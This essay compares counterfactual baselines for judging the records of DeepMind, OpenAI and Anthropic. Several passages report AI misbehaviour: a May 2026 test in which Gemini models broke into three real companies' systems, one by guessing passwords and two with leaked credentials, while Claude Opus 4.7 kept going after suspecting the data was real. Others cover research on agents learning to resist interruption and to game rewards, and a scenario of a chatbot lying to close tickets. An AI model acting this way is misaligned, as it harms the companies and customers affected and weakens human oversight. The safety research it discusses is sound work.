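# Counterfactual baselines for judging a safety-motivated AI lab's record

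## The three comparisons and how they change a verdict

A baseline is the situation or conduct against which someone judges a company's record. It is counterfactual when it describes something that did not happen, such as a world in which nobody founded the company. Safety-motivated labs are companies that build frontier AI (models among the most capable at the time) and give reducing the dangers of AI as a reason for their existence. The best known are Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics and defenders of these labs often agree on what a lab did but disagree on whether it did well, because they use different baselines.

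### The labs and the reasons they gave

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. In an interview at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that their business plan had two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Neither step mentions safety, but Legg showed concern for it more clearly. He told job applicants how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do practically any cognitive task a human can) might arrive and what risks it could pose. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, he also led the team that works on making such systems do what their creators intend. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, in 2023.

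OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and $1 billion in pledges. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that human-level AI could do society immense good or immense damage, and that the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for all above its own interest. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release the same day, and in that copy OpenAI wanted AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's own page has "as possible", without "safely".

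Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei, who had been vice-president of research, his sister Daniela, who had been vice-president of safety and policy, and at least nine others, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest statement of their reason. It argues that an organisation that gives priority to safety has to work with large models, because the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It concedes that such research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

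### Three baselines and three scores

Three baselines recur in arguments about these companies. The absence baseline is the world in which nobody founded the lab, and its staff, money and customers went wherever they would have gone. The replacement baseline is what an ordinary profit-driven firm with the same resources and market position would have done. The ideal baseline is what an actor that put safety first would have done, within stated limits on what was possible. Whichever one a judge picks, the verdict is a subtraction:

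verdict = value of the actual record − value of the baseline

Suppose we score worlds on a single scale, where higher is better. The figures here are invented. The actual world, which includes the lab, scores 40.

| Baseline | Value of the baseline | Verdict on the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Absence: nobody founded the lab | 45 | −5 |
| Replacement: a profit-driven firm in its place | 30 | +10 |
| Ideal: an actor that put safety first | 80 | −40 |

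The same conduct earns a mild reproach, some praise or a severe condemnation depending on the baseline, and the three verdicts are consistent. A critic who thinks the world would have been slightly better without the lab does not contradict a defender who thinks an ordinary firm would have behaved worse in its place. The verdicts also differ in how sensitive they are to error. If the guess of 45 could be off by ten points either way, we don't know whether the lab made the world better or worse, but the same error in the figure of 80 would still leave the lab far short of the ideal. A real judge must also put the pace of AI progress, the quality of safety research and much else on one scale, and two judges who share a baseline can disagree about how to do that.

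The absence baseline includes a great deal of AI development by other people, because others would probably have filled Anthropic's place in the market. Without Anthropic, some of its founders might have stayed at OpenAI, and others might have gone to universities or started a different company. Its investors would have had the same money to invest, and customers who wanted a language model would have bought one elsewhere.

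It still differs from the replacement baseline, where one firm holds the lab's whole staff, funding and market position and only the motive changes. The invented 45 could be a weighted average of two outcomes. Suppose there was a one in four chance that, without the lab, a profit-driven firm would have filled its entire place, giving a world worth 30. In the other three cases out of four, people and money would have scattered among existing organisations, giving a world worth 50 because there would have been one fewer well-funded competitor. The average is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 50 = 45. If the chance of a full replacement rises to one half, the average falls to 40 and the verdict to zero. If it rises to three in four, the average falls to 35 and the lab scores +5, even though it has done nothing differently.

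A dispute about whether somebody should have founded a lab is thus largely about a probability that nobody can observe, and people who try to estimate Anthropic's effect disagree even about whether it is positive or negative. Today's rivals are a flawed baseline because some of them changed their own conduct in response to the lab being judged.

The ideal baseline means little until the judge specifies what the ideal actor could do. In the conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis said that with a magic wand he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, with the best scientists criticising one another's work, even if AGI then came perhaps ten years later. No single company could have arranged that, because the serious competitors would have had to join. An ideal actor with DeepMind's actual funds and rivals might have reached only 55 on the invented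 scale, which would shrink the shortfall from 40 points to 15. A judge who ignores such limits risks the nirvana fallacy, condemning a real arrangement for falling short of an ideal that was never available.

### The founding, a standing policy and a single decision

The baseline also has to fit what is being judged. "Is Anthropic good?" can be a question about its founding, an ongoing policy, or a single decision, and each has a different counterfactual.

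The absence baseline suits questions about the founding. A historian is likely to ask these, and so is an early investor, whose money helps determine whether the lab will exist. Under this baseline, everything that followed from the founding counts, including effects the founders did not intend, such as a rival that sped up in response.

Judging the lab's founding is less useful to a regulator, because no rule can now undo it. A regulator is more concerned with a standing policy, such as a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. The natural comparisons are the same lab with a different policy and an ordinary firm with its usual policy. An investor who arrives when the lab is already large is in much the same position and will want to know whether the policy can survive commercial pressure.

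Judging a single decision, such as a release or a contract, means holding the lab, its rivals and its past fixed and changing only that decision. Job applicants can judge their own decision the same way, by comparing the lab with them in the post to the lab with whoever would otherwise get it. They also have to judge the policies they would work under. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with Legg left her worried about her children's future.

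The comparisons can give different answers. Someone may think that founding the lab was a mistake and still have good reason to work there, since closing it now would not undo the effects of founding it. A lab can also make the best available choice at every step and still have been a bad thing to found, if its founding created the situation that limited it to those choices.

### "If I do not do it, someone worse will"

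Most defences of a safety-motivated lab rest on a general argument about replacement. In a passage that the forum commenter kouteiheika quoted with some scorn, Anthropic described its course as a calculated bet, reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

Philosophers had argued over the same reasoning long before. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart defended and Bernard Williams criticized the theory that the rightness of an action depends only on its consequences. Williams imagined a chemist named George, who has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health, has small children and cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points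 out that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the post will go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

Williams thought a utilitarian would tell George to take the job and would find the answer obvious. This reasoning relies on what Williams called negative responsibility, the idea that if I know my refusal will lead to a worse outcome, I am responsible for that outcome even when someone else brings it about. Williams held that the utilitarian answer is wrong for George, because people are specially responsible for what they themselves do, and George may have built his life around his opposition to these weapons. Demanding that he drop that commitment because another man's zeal changes the calculation turns him into a channel for other people's projects, which Williams called an attack on his integrity.

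The integrity objection has most force for an AI lab employee who believes that nobody should build such systems. It has less for founders such as Hassabis, who wanted AGI built and worried about how. Williams did not think that integrity should always decide the matter. In his companion case, an officer will have twenty captives killed unless a traveller named Jim shoots one of them, and Williams supposed that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot. Founders who expect a catastrophe from careless developers may see themselves in Jim's position. Unlike Jim, though, they can only predict what will happen if they refuse, and they have nobody's consent, while the captives are begging Jim to accept.

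George's case is also simpler than a founder's. His post already exists and a known person is waiting to fill it, so George's absence and his replacement lead to the same outcome. The founder of a lab creates a new post, so the comparison depends on the probability that someone else would have created it and been worse. Changing that probability moved the invented score from −5 to +5.

Williams admitted that examples like his limit the alternatives, and thought this objection applied particularly to George's case. A person worried about AI in 2015 or 2021 could have done research at a university, advised a government or campaigned for regulation. He also warned that such examples start in the middle of the story, so nobody asks how the person came to face that choice. That warning applies to any lab that defends today's decision by pointing to competition its own founding helped intensify.

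Some effects that Williams set aside in George's case are relevant to a company. One is precedent, since other people may copy an act in circumstances where it does harm. Williams thought George was too private a figure for this to matter. But a lab that raises large sums on a published argument is public, and a less careful founder can use the same argument.

Jonathan Glover, who was more sympathetic to judging actions by their consequences, took up the subject two years later. Glover (1975) observed that most people are reluctant to take the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, but that it is hard to rebut for anyone who judges actions mainly or wholly by the difference they make. According to the lecture notes in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), he accepted that an action that truly makes no difference is not wrong, but thought people often believe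 their actions make no difference when they do.

In one of Glover's examples, a hundred bandits rob a village of its lunch by each taking one bean from each of a hundred plates of a hundred beans. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit could claim to have harmed nobody. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, which is a hundred beans, or one villager's lunch. Likewise, if ten labs each bring dangerous systems a few weeks closer, each is responsible for its few weeks. The principle does not settle the case in which another lab would have supplied exactly those weeks. Glover's idea of spirals is more useful there. A party that loses votes looks hopeless and loses more, so a vote that seems wasted can matter. Entry into the AI race might work similarly, with each new lab attracting capital and talent that make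 the next one easier to start.

The main objection to the argument is that it can excuse every participant at once. If three labs are each better than the firm that would otherwise take their place, each scores +10 against the replacement baseline, because each calculation holds the other two labs' behavior fixed. No calculation includes what the three could have achieved by holding back together, so all three score well while taking part in a race they say they did not want.

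A partial reply is that every lab can be right that "someone else will," but if two labs each claim that the other is worse, at least one is wrong. Saying "someone worse will" therefore requires evidence about conduct, which an appeal to inevitability alone does not. The reply is only partial because each lab begins as the judge in its own case and can always point to a worse firm that does not yet exist. OpenAI's founders argued in 2015 that the world needed an institution that would put the common good first, and within six years at least eleven OpenAI employees had left for a company that made a closely related argument.

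Asking "what if everyone did it?" is not enough either. Glover doubted that test because the answer depends on how one describes the act, and "founding an AI company" and "founding an AI company in order to make AI safer" will give different results. He was more troubled that, if the argument became popular, people would use specious versions of it to justify terrible behaviour. According to Pomona College, he considered whether those who accept the argument should keep it to themselves. A company that uses the argument to hire and raise money can hardly keep it private.

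Hassabis has described the labs' position as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting although all would do better by cooperating. In the interview that McDowell published, he said that a lab that takes more time to make a model safer gives an advantage to one that simply releases. If he is right, a lab may be right that its own restraint would change little, and restraint has to come from an agreement or rule that also binds the others. Hassabis thought this would need some form of government involvement.

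## Google's AI work with and without DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, Hal Hodson's history of the lab in The Economist's magazine *1843*. Because Google has owned DeepMind for most of the lab's existence, the natural way to judge the lab is to ask how Google would have behaved without it. Google had a second AI group until 2023, and that group's work gives some idea of the answer.

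### What Google would have built anyway

Google started Google Brain in 2011. In 2017, Google researchers outside DeepMind published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Google's own groups then built BERT in 2018, the conversational model LaMDA in 2021 and PaLM in 2022, also outside DeepMind. In February 2023, two months before DeepMind merged with Google Brain, Google announced Bard, its answer to OpenAI's ChatGPT, which ran on LaMDA.

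Without DeepMind, Google would therefore almost certainly still have had large language models by the early 2020s, and would have released them once a rival released its own. The timing of the rival's release is less certain. DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and drew talent and money to the field, and OpenAI's founders were partly responding to Google's ownership of DeepMind. Without these influences, ChatGPT might have come later, and Google might have kept LaMDA from the public for longer.

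DeepMind might also have had a different owner. Facebook reportedly negotiated to buy it in 2013. 9to5Google, drawing on Hodson's article, noted that DeepMind could have stayed independent but that Google offered computing power and cash. A DeepMind owned by Facebook is a different counterfactual from the absence baseline, under which some of DeepMind's researchers might have joined Google Brain.

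### The terms of the sale

In the year before the sale, Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. 9to5Google reported that the agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind might build. A profit-driven seller would have had little reason to ask for these terms, and Google would have had no reason to write them for Google Brain.

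Any effect they had is hard to find. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups, but one of them is still secret* reported in 2017 that, according to Suleyman, the board dealt with questions about AGI, a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook. Outsiders did not know who sat on it. Its control over AGI would begin only once DeepMind had built it, so this power could not restrain anything Google released before then.

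DeepMind did set up bodies that outsiders could see. From 2016, a panel of nine experts reviewed DeepMind's work with Britain's National Health Service, according to Quartz. In October 2017 DeepMind added an ethics and society unit, and IndustryWeek's *Alphabet's DeepMind Forms Ethics Unit for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) quoted the unit's premise that all AI applications should stay "under meaningful human control". Neither body had authority over Google's products.

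DeepMind's leaders meanwhile sought a stronger legal position. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Google's parent, Alphabet, called off the talks in late April 2021. Fudzilla (2021) reported that Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over and that an ethics board composed mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications. Suleyman, who had moved to Google, sat on the board, and DeepMind said Lila Ibrahim would join him.

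Alphabet refused DeepMind's request for independence, and it would be unfair to blame DeepMind for that refusal. But DeepMind's founders had chosen to sell the company, and an owner can always decline to let a subsidiary go. Their weak position in 2021 was a self-created constraint, meaning a pressure on a lab that results from its own earlier free choice.

It is debatable how freely DeepMind chose to sell to Google. Hodson reported that it raised £2 million early on, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel, but sums of that size could not have kept any lab at the frontier for long. OpenAI and Anthropic later raised billions without selling themselves outright, but investors in 2014 had seen much less evidence that AI would be profitable.

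### Safety research

DeepMind's technical safety work is easier to attribute to the lab because its researchers published it. The World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016) described one early paper, "Safely Interruptible Agents", by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University. A system that learns from rewards may receive less reward when a person interrupts it, so it may learn to prevent interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong defined the conditions under which interruptions leave the system's learning undisturbed. They proved that Q-learning, a common learning method, already meets this definition because it estimates the value of the best next action even when someone forces a different one. Another method, Sarsa, needs a small modification.

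In 2017 DeepMind tested whether AI systems would learn to cheat in simple game worlds (Meyer 2017, *Alphabet's DeepMind Is Using Games to Discover If Artificial Intelligence Can Break*). In some of the games the researchers kept a hidden score for behaving as intended, separate from the reward the system could see. Two standard systems of the time pursued the reward and did badly on the hidden score.

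Google would have had some safety research without DeepMind. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah were at Google Brain in 2016 when they and several colleagues wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", one of the field's founding papers. Both later left for OpenAI and then helped found Anthropic, while DeepMind kept a standing safety team. That team is probably DeepMind's most durable addition to Google, although safety research can speed up development as well as slow it. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI showed how to train systems on human judgments of their behaviour. The method began as safety research but later helped turn raw language models into usable products such as ChatGPT.

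### How much faster Google moved

DeepMind contributed little to Google's products in its early years. Analytics India Magazine listed its contributions as speech generation for Google Assistant, a battery feature for Android phones and a system that reduced the energy used to cool data centres. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the lab a long-term investment. In its accounts for 2021, DeepMind (2022) still described its business as machine-learning research, including research and development services for other companies in the group.

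DeepMind's published research probably did more to speed up AI than its products did. In 2022 it trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), on far more text than was usual. It outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same computing budget. Any developer could use that finding to get a better model for the same money.

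The April 2023 merger brought DeepMind directly into the commercial contest. Alphabet decided on it five months after ChatGPT's release, and Hassabis agreed to run the combined group. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer, credits Hassabis with bringing in "strike teams", a method from video-game development. He moved researchers onto shared code with defined goals, which helped Google's Gemini models outrank OpenAI's on benchmarks within two and a half years.

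That claim needs some discounting. Mallaby's book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, and Mallaby may credit him with what Google's chips, money and Brain researchers would have achieved anyway. But if Mallaby is even half right, DeepMind's leadership made Google a faster competitor in a race that Hassabis says he would have preferred to avoid.

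### Safety rules, late documents and the weapons pledge

Google DeepMind, the merged group, has also written rules for itself. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Google DeepMind)*, a catalogue entry with a machine-generated summary, lists a Responsible AI Council and risk testing among the measures the company described in October 2023. The Frontier Safety Framework, which followed in May 2024, defines critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm without added safeguards, and sets out how the company will test for them.

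The framework is an internal rule, so Google can rewrite it and no outsider can enforce it. Google might well have adopted something similar without DeepMind, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all had frameworks by early 2025. But DeepMind's safety team gave Google people who could carry out the tests.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model, to the public in March 2025 and labelled it experimental. About three weeks later, it published the model card, the document that reports a model's tests and limitations. The first version contained little detail on dangerous capabilities, and a fuller report followed at the end of April. One forum writer judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as likely as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to be capable enough to need Anthropic's stricter safeguards, and that Google's safeguards were much worse.

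Google DeepMind builds Gemini and reports on its safety, so it bears much more responsibility here than it does for the failed autonomy talks. Google's product managers may have pushed for the release date, but no public record shows who chose it. Either way, the delay looks like a free choice, meaning the lab had an alternative that would have left it able to compete. Google could have waited three weeks, or finished the document sooner, without losing its place at the frontier.

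Responsibility for the weapons pledge is more divided. Google adopted its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The protests took place mainly within Google, so the pledge would probably have existed without DeepMind. Google removed the pledge in February 2025. The principles were Google's, but Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, signed the post announcing the change. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

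Hassabis may have had no power to stop the change, but he could have declined to put his name to it. DeepMind's founders had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of the 2014 sale, so he was defending the removal of a limit he had once sought. Google would probably have dropped the pledge without DeepMind too, because the commercial and political reasons for doing so had nothing to do with the lab. The episode therefore counts for little under the absence baseline but heavily under the ideal one.

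### The Gemini test of May 2026

In May 2026 a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). The outside evaluator, Irregular, had asked the model to retrieve information from software belonging to a fictional company. A real company had the same name, and Irregular had unintentionally left internet access open. In one case the model guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two it used login details it found in a public repository.

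The faulty test was Irregular's, and neither DeepMind nor Google decided to attack anyone. Sabin also cited a source who said that the AI labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which would put some responsibility on the labs. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were involved in similar incidents with the same evaluator. Meta was not founded to make AI safer, so a Google without DeepMind would probably have had a similar accident too.

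The model's next actions are better evidence about its developer. Google said that in all three cases the model stopped once it determined that the companies were real, and Bangla Mirror's *Gemini hacks 3 company's system during cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that Google did not regard the incidents as misalignment, meaning a model pursuing ends its developers did not intend. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 continued in a similar test after suspecting that the data was real, according to Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test*. If Google's account is accurate, DeepMind's training deserves some credit. But the account is Google's own, and Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, objected that models were still going out of bounds and carrying out real cyberattacks.

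Google chose to stay silent afterwards. Irregular told the labs in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until journalists asked in September. It argued that the intrusions had done no damage and resembled the work of friendly hackers who report security flaws. Competition did not force Google to keep quiet, since OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents over the summer and remained in business. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, answered for the company, which suggests that the parent company handled the matter. It is unknown whether anyone at DeepMind argued for earlier disclosure.

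### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as stand-ins

Nobody can observe a Google without DeepMind, and other large technology companies don't work as substitutes, each for a different reason.

Meta is the closest comparison to a Google without DeepMind, because it set up its own AI laboratory in 2013 and has trained large models since. But a Google without DeepMind might have been more cautious than Meta. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's laboratory for years, publicly dismissed fears of AI catastrophe, and Meta released the weights of many models, which lets anyone download and alter them. Google Brain had Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Google also had a search business to protect, which gave it a commercial reason to keep unreliable chatbots from the public.

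Microsoft obtained its frontier models mainly from OpenAI, in which it first invested in 2019. For years, comparing Google with Microsoft therefore meant comparing one safety-motivated lab with another lab's customer. Suleyman also joined Microsoft in 2024 to lead its consumer AI. This makes Microsoft a contaminated comparator, meaning that the lab being judged changed its rival's conduct.

Amazon has relied heavily on Anthropic, investing in the company and selling its models, and Amazon's own models have mostly trailed the frontier. A company with less capable models faces fewer hard decisions about releasing them, so a clean record at Amazon would be weak evidence of how Google would have behaved without DeepMind.

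The stand-ins are more useful for narrow questions, such as when a company agreed to government testing. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their most powerful models before release, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had made such agreements under the previous administration, so Google's timing matched that of the ordinary firms. This is only weak evidence about DeepMind, because the government may have set the order of the agreements, and the announcement later disappeared from the department's website.

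### A world with no safety-minded founders

"A Quiet AGI Timeline", a scenario from an essay that circulated on AI risk forums, imagines a world in which nobody worries early about AGI and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories do most of the research. Language models arrive in 2021 as an unremarkable cloud service, and companies spend little on training them with human feedback because customers are expected to deal with bad output themselves.

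Accidents follow, and companies treat them as engineering faults. A telecom company's system, trained to close support tickets quickly, learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. Regulators respond case by case. Funding for very large models arrives late, when hardware is better, so progress is abrupt. By 2028 people see safety as urgent, but they have already handed many of their decisions to automated systems. The writer concluded that a world without safety-minded labs would not have developed AI more slowly or had more time to solve the problem.

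The essay's writer admitted that the scenario is a story, not evidence. One commenter thought that a world without the early AI-risk thinkers would look much more like ours, perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025, with less work on making AI do what people intend. Science fiction, Deep Blue's chess victory and falling hardware costs had already made thinking machines a familiar idea. The writer replied that this treats technology as predetermined, and pointed to solar power, which people largely abandoned for decades when the excitement and market pressure went away. Another commenter suggested that harm from companion chatbots might have revived concern about values, then conceded that this was unlikely, given how little had been done about Meta's chatbots.

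In an earlier forum exchange, one participant estimated that the AI-risk community, including through its part in founding all three labs, had brought AGI about five years closer. Another argued that even a ten-year head start in research would bring AGI forward by less than four years, because hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime and late starters could quickly make the easy gains. That argument depends on progress coming mostly from computing power. If it came mostly from a long sequence of difficult ideas, late starters would have to work through the same sequence, and the head start would bring AGI forward by closer to the full ten years.

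These guesses cover all three labs and their wider circle, so DeepMind's share must be smaller. The essay is also less informative about Google than about the field, because its scenario assumes that Google Brain carries on and that nobody sets up a safety team there. The 2016 paper by Amodei and Olah makes the assumption about the safety team doubtful.

### The verdict under each baseline

Under the absence baseline, it is unclear whether DeepMind's overall effect was good or bad. Google would almost certainly have built large models anyway. DeepMind probably brought the contest forward, by months or perhaps a few years, and it gave Google a safety team that would otherwise have been smaller or less stable. Whether that was a good exchange depends on whether governments and researchers would have used the extra time or wasted it, as they do in the quiet timeline.

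Compared with an ordinary research group in its place (the replacement baseline), DeepMind has a mildly favourable record, a judgement made with moderate confidence. Such a group would be very unlikely to have asked for an ethics board with control over AGI or spent a decade studying how to keep AI systems interruptible. Most of the advantage is in research. It is much harder to see in Google's public conduct since the merger, because the late model card and the silence over the test are what one would expect from an ordinary firm.

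DeepMind falls short of the ideal baseline even when that baseline assumes strict limits on what was possible, and this is the most certain of the three verdicts. An ideal actor inside Google could not have made Alphabet grant independence or keep the weapons pledge. But in 2014, when it could still refuse to sell, it could have insisted on publishing the safety agreement and naming the board. In 2025 it could have withheld Hassabis's signature and pressed Google to publish the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card on release day. None of these steps required a rival to cooperate.

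## OpenAI against a rival start-up and against its own charter

The three baselines used for DeepMind also apply to OpenAI. A fourth, the self-set standard, applies because OpenAI published an unusually specific account of how it would behave. This standard is the conduct a lab has publicly promised, and applying it means comparing the lab's actual record with the record it would have had if it had kept its promises.

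A self-set standard is usually less demanding than the ideal baseline, since companies tend to promise only what they expect they can do, but it is harder to dismiss. A lab can object that an ideal actor never had to pay salaries or buy chips, but it can't object that its own promise was unfair, because it knew its finances better than any critic when it made the promise. It can still argue, sometimes correctly, that circumstances changed.

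Ranking labs by how well they keep their promises rewards vagueness, because a lab that promises nothing can't break its word. A promise can also be a mistake. OpenAI promised to stay at the leading edge of AI, which a lab that put safety first might have refused to do.

### The Charter

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that its primary duty was to humanity. It expected to need substantial resources, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among staff and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. It committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe. It also argued that safety and policy advocacy would not be enough unless OpenAI was itself at the cutting edge.

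OpenAI's most unusual promise was to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

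This promise is easier to keep than it looks. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close the rival is to building AGI. The promise also applies only when another lab is ahead, so the better OpenAI does at staying ahead, the less likely it is to have to stand aside. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign that includes former OpenAI staff, quoted Altman's view that AGI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. That forecast doesn't require OpenAI to stand aside unless he also believes that a safer lab will get there first.

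### The field without OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the longer text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while the staff received start-up-style pay. That November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone could release technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails OpenAI later published.

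Musk had a more personal worry. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quoted Brockman and Sutskever as saying he was concerned that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". The founders were thus making the replacement argument, but they objected mainly to the power Google and DeepMind would have, and less to the risk that they would be careless. Adding a second developer is the remedy for a single dominant one, but it also makes a race more likely. Three years later, OpenAI warned about such a race in its Charter.

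If nobody had founded OpenAI, many of its first researchers would probably have worked for Google. Sutskever came from Google Brain, and Transformer reported that Altman heard DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole OpenAI team. Google already had LaMDA, so without OpenAI it would likely have had a wide lead in the early 2020s and less reason to release anything. It seems plausible that the public contest would have started a year or two later, though nobody can measure the delay.

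There would also be fewer competitors today, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and Musk started xAI after his break with it. People who feared one dominant lab therefore helped create at least three more. People will see this as a success or as the main harm OpenAI has done, depending on whether they worry more about Google's dominance or about haste.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

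By 2017 OpenAI's founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the undisputed facts in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw) in Musk's later lawsuit. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, while the other founders seemed to prefer a for-profit affiliate. When Musk threatened to stop his funding unless they committed to the nonprofit, Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about it. In private notes that November, Brockman wrote that they really wanted a for-profit company. He added that if they converted within three months, any claim to be committed to the nonprofit would have been a lie.

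In March 2019, a year after Musk left the board, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that limited what investors and employees could earn. The limit was high, since the nonprofit would share in the remaining returns only after a sum "north of $250 billion". OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July for the right to up to $20 billion in profits. It also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and got an exclusive licence to sell one model for a year. When it invested another $10 billion in 2023, its limit was $60 billion and grew by 20% a year from January 2025, enough to double it in under four years.

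An ordinary venture-funded start-up would have sold uncapped shares from the beginning and had no nonprofit controlling it. A $250 billion cap on returns restrains investors only if the company becomes one of the most valuable in history. OpenAI had that case in mind, because AGI might produce enormous wealth, and anything above the cap would then go to the nonprofit.

The Charter did not rule out this arrangement, since OpenAI had written there that it would need substantial resources. Closed models did not breach it either, because OpenAI had predicted that safety concerns would reduce how much it published. The arrangement is harder to reconcile with the Charter's promise to minimise conflicts of interest, because a year later OpenAI gave its employees a financial stake in growth and made itself dependent on one investor for computing power.

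OpenAI had little choice but to take some outside investment if it meant to stay at the frontier. It said the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors in total, although it had announced $1 billion at its launch. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reproduces emails in which Musk wrote that the project "needs billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI probably had more freedom over the terms, such as how high to set the profit cap or whether to keep safety researchers on the nonprofit's payroll.

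### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In its Charter, OpenAI had committed to safety research without naming an amount, so the pledge made that commitment specific enough to check.

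An ordinary start-up would have had no reason to make such a pledge. It would have paid for research that made its products more reliable, but not for research on controlling superhuman systems, which no customer was asking for.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. People familiar with the team told Fortune that month that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. Altman restated the pledge that summer as at least 20% for safety efforts across the whole company, which is easier to meet. The original four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could say it has not yet missed a deadline. Outsiders cannot check either version of the pledge unless OpenAI publishes how it divides its computing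 power.

OpenAI seems to have chosen freely not to give the team the computing power it had promised. The pledge was for a fixed amount, a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so it became easier to keep as the company bought more. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the total. Chips were scarce at the time, and diverting them to the team would have slowed some products, but it is hard to believe that OpenAI would have lost its place at the frontier as a result.

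### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Founders and large investors usually control the board of a venture-funded start-up, and its directors answer to shareholders. Such a board might dismiss a chief executive it distrusted, but it would be very unlikely to do so during rapid growth without consulting its main investor. OpenAI's directors told Microsoft only shortly before announcing their chief executive's dismissal. They could do this because investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, as the founders had intended.

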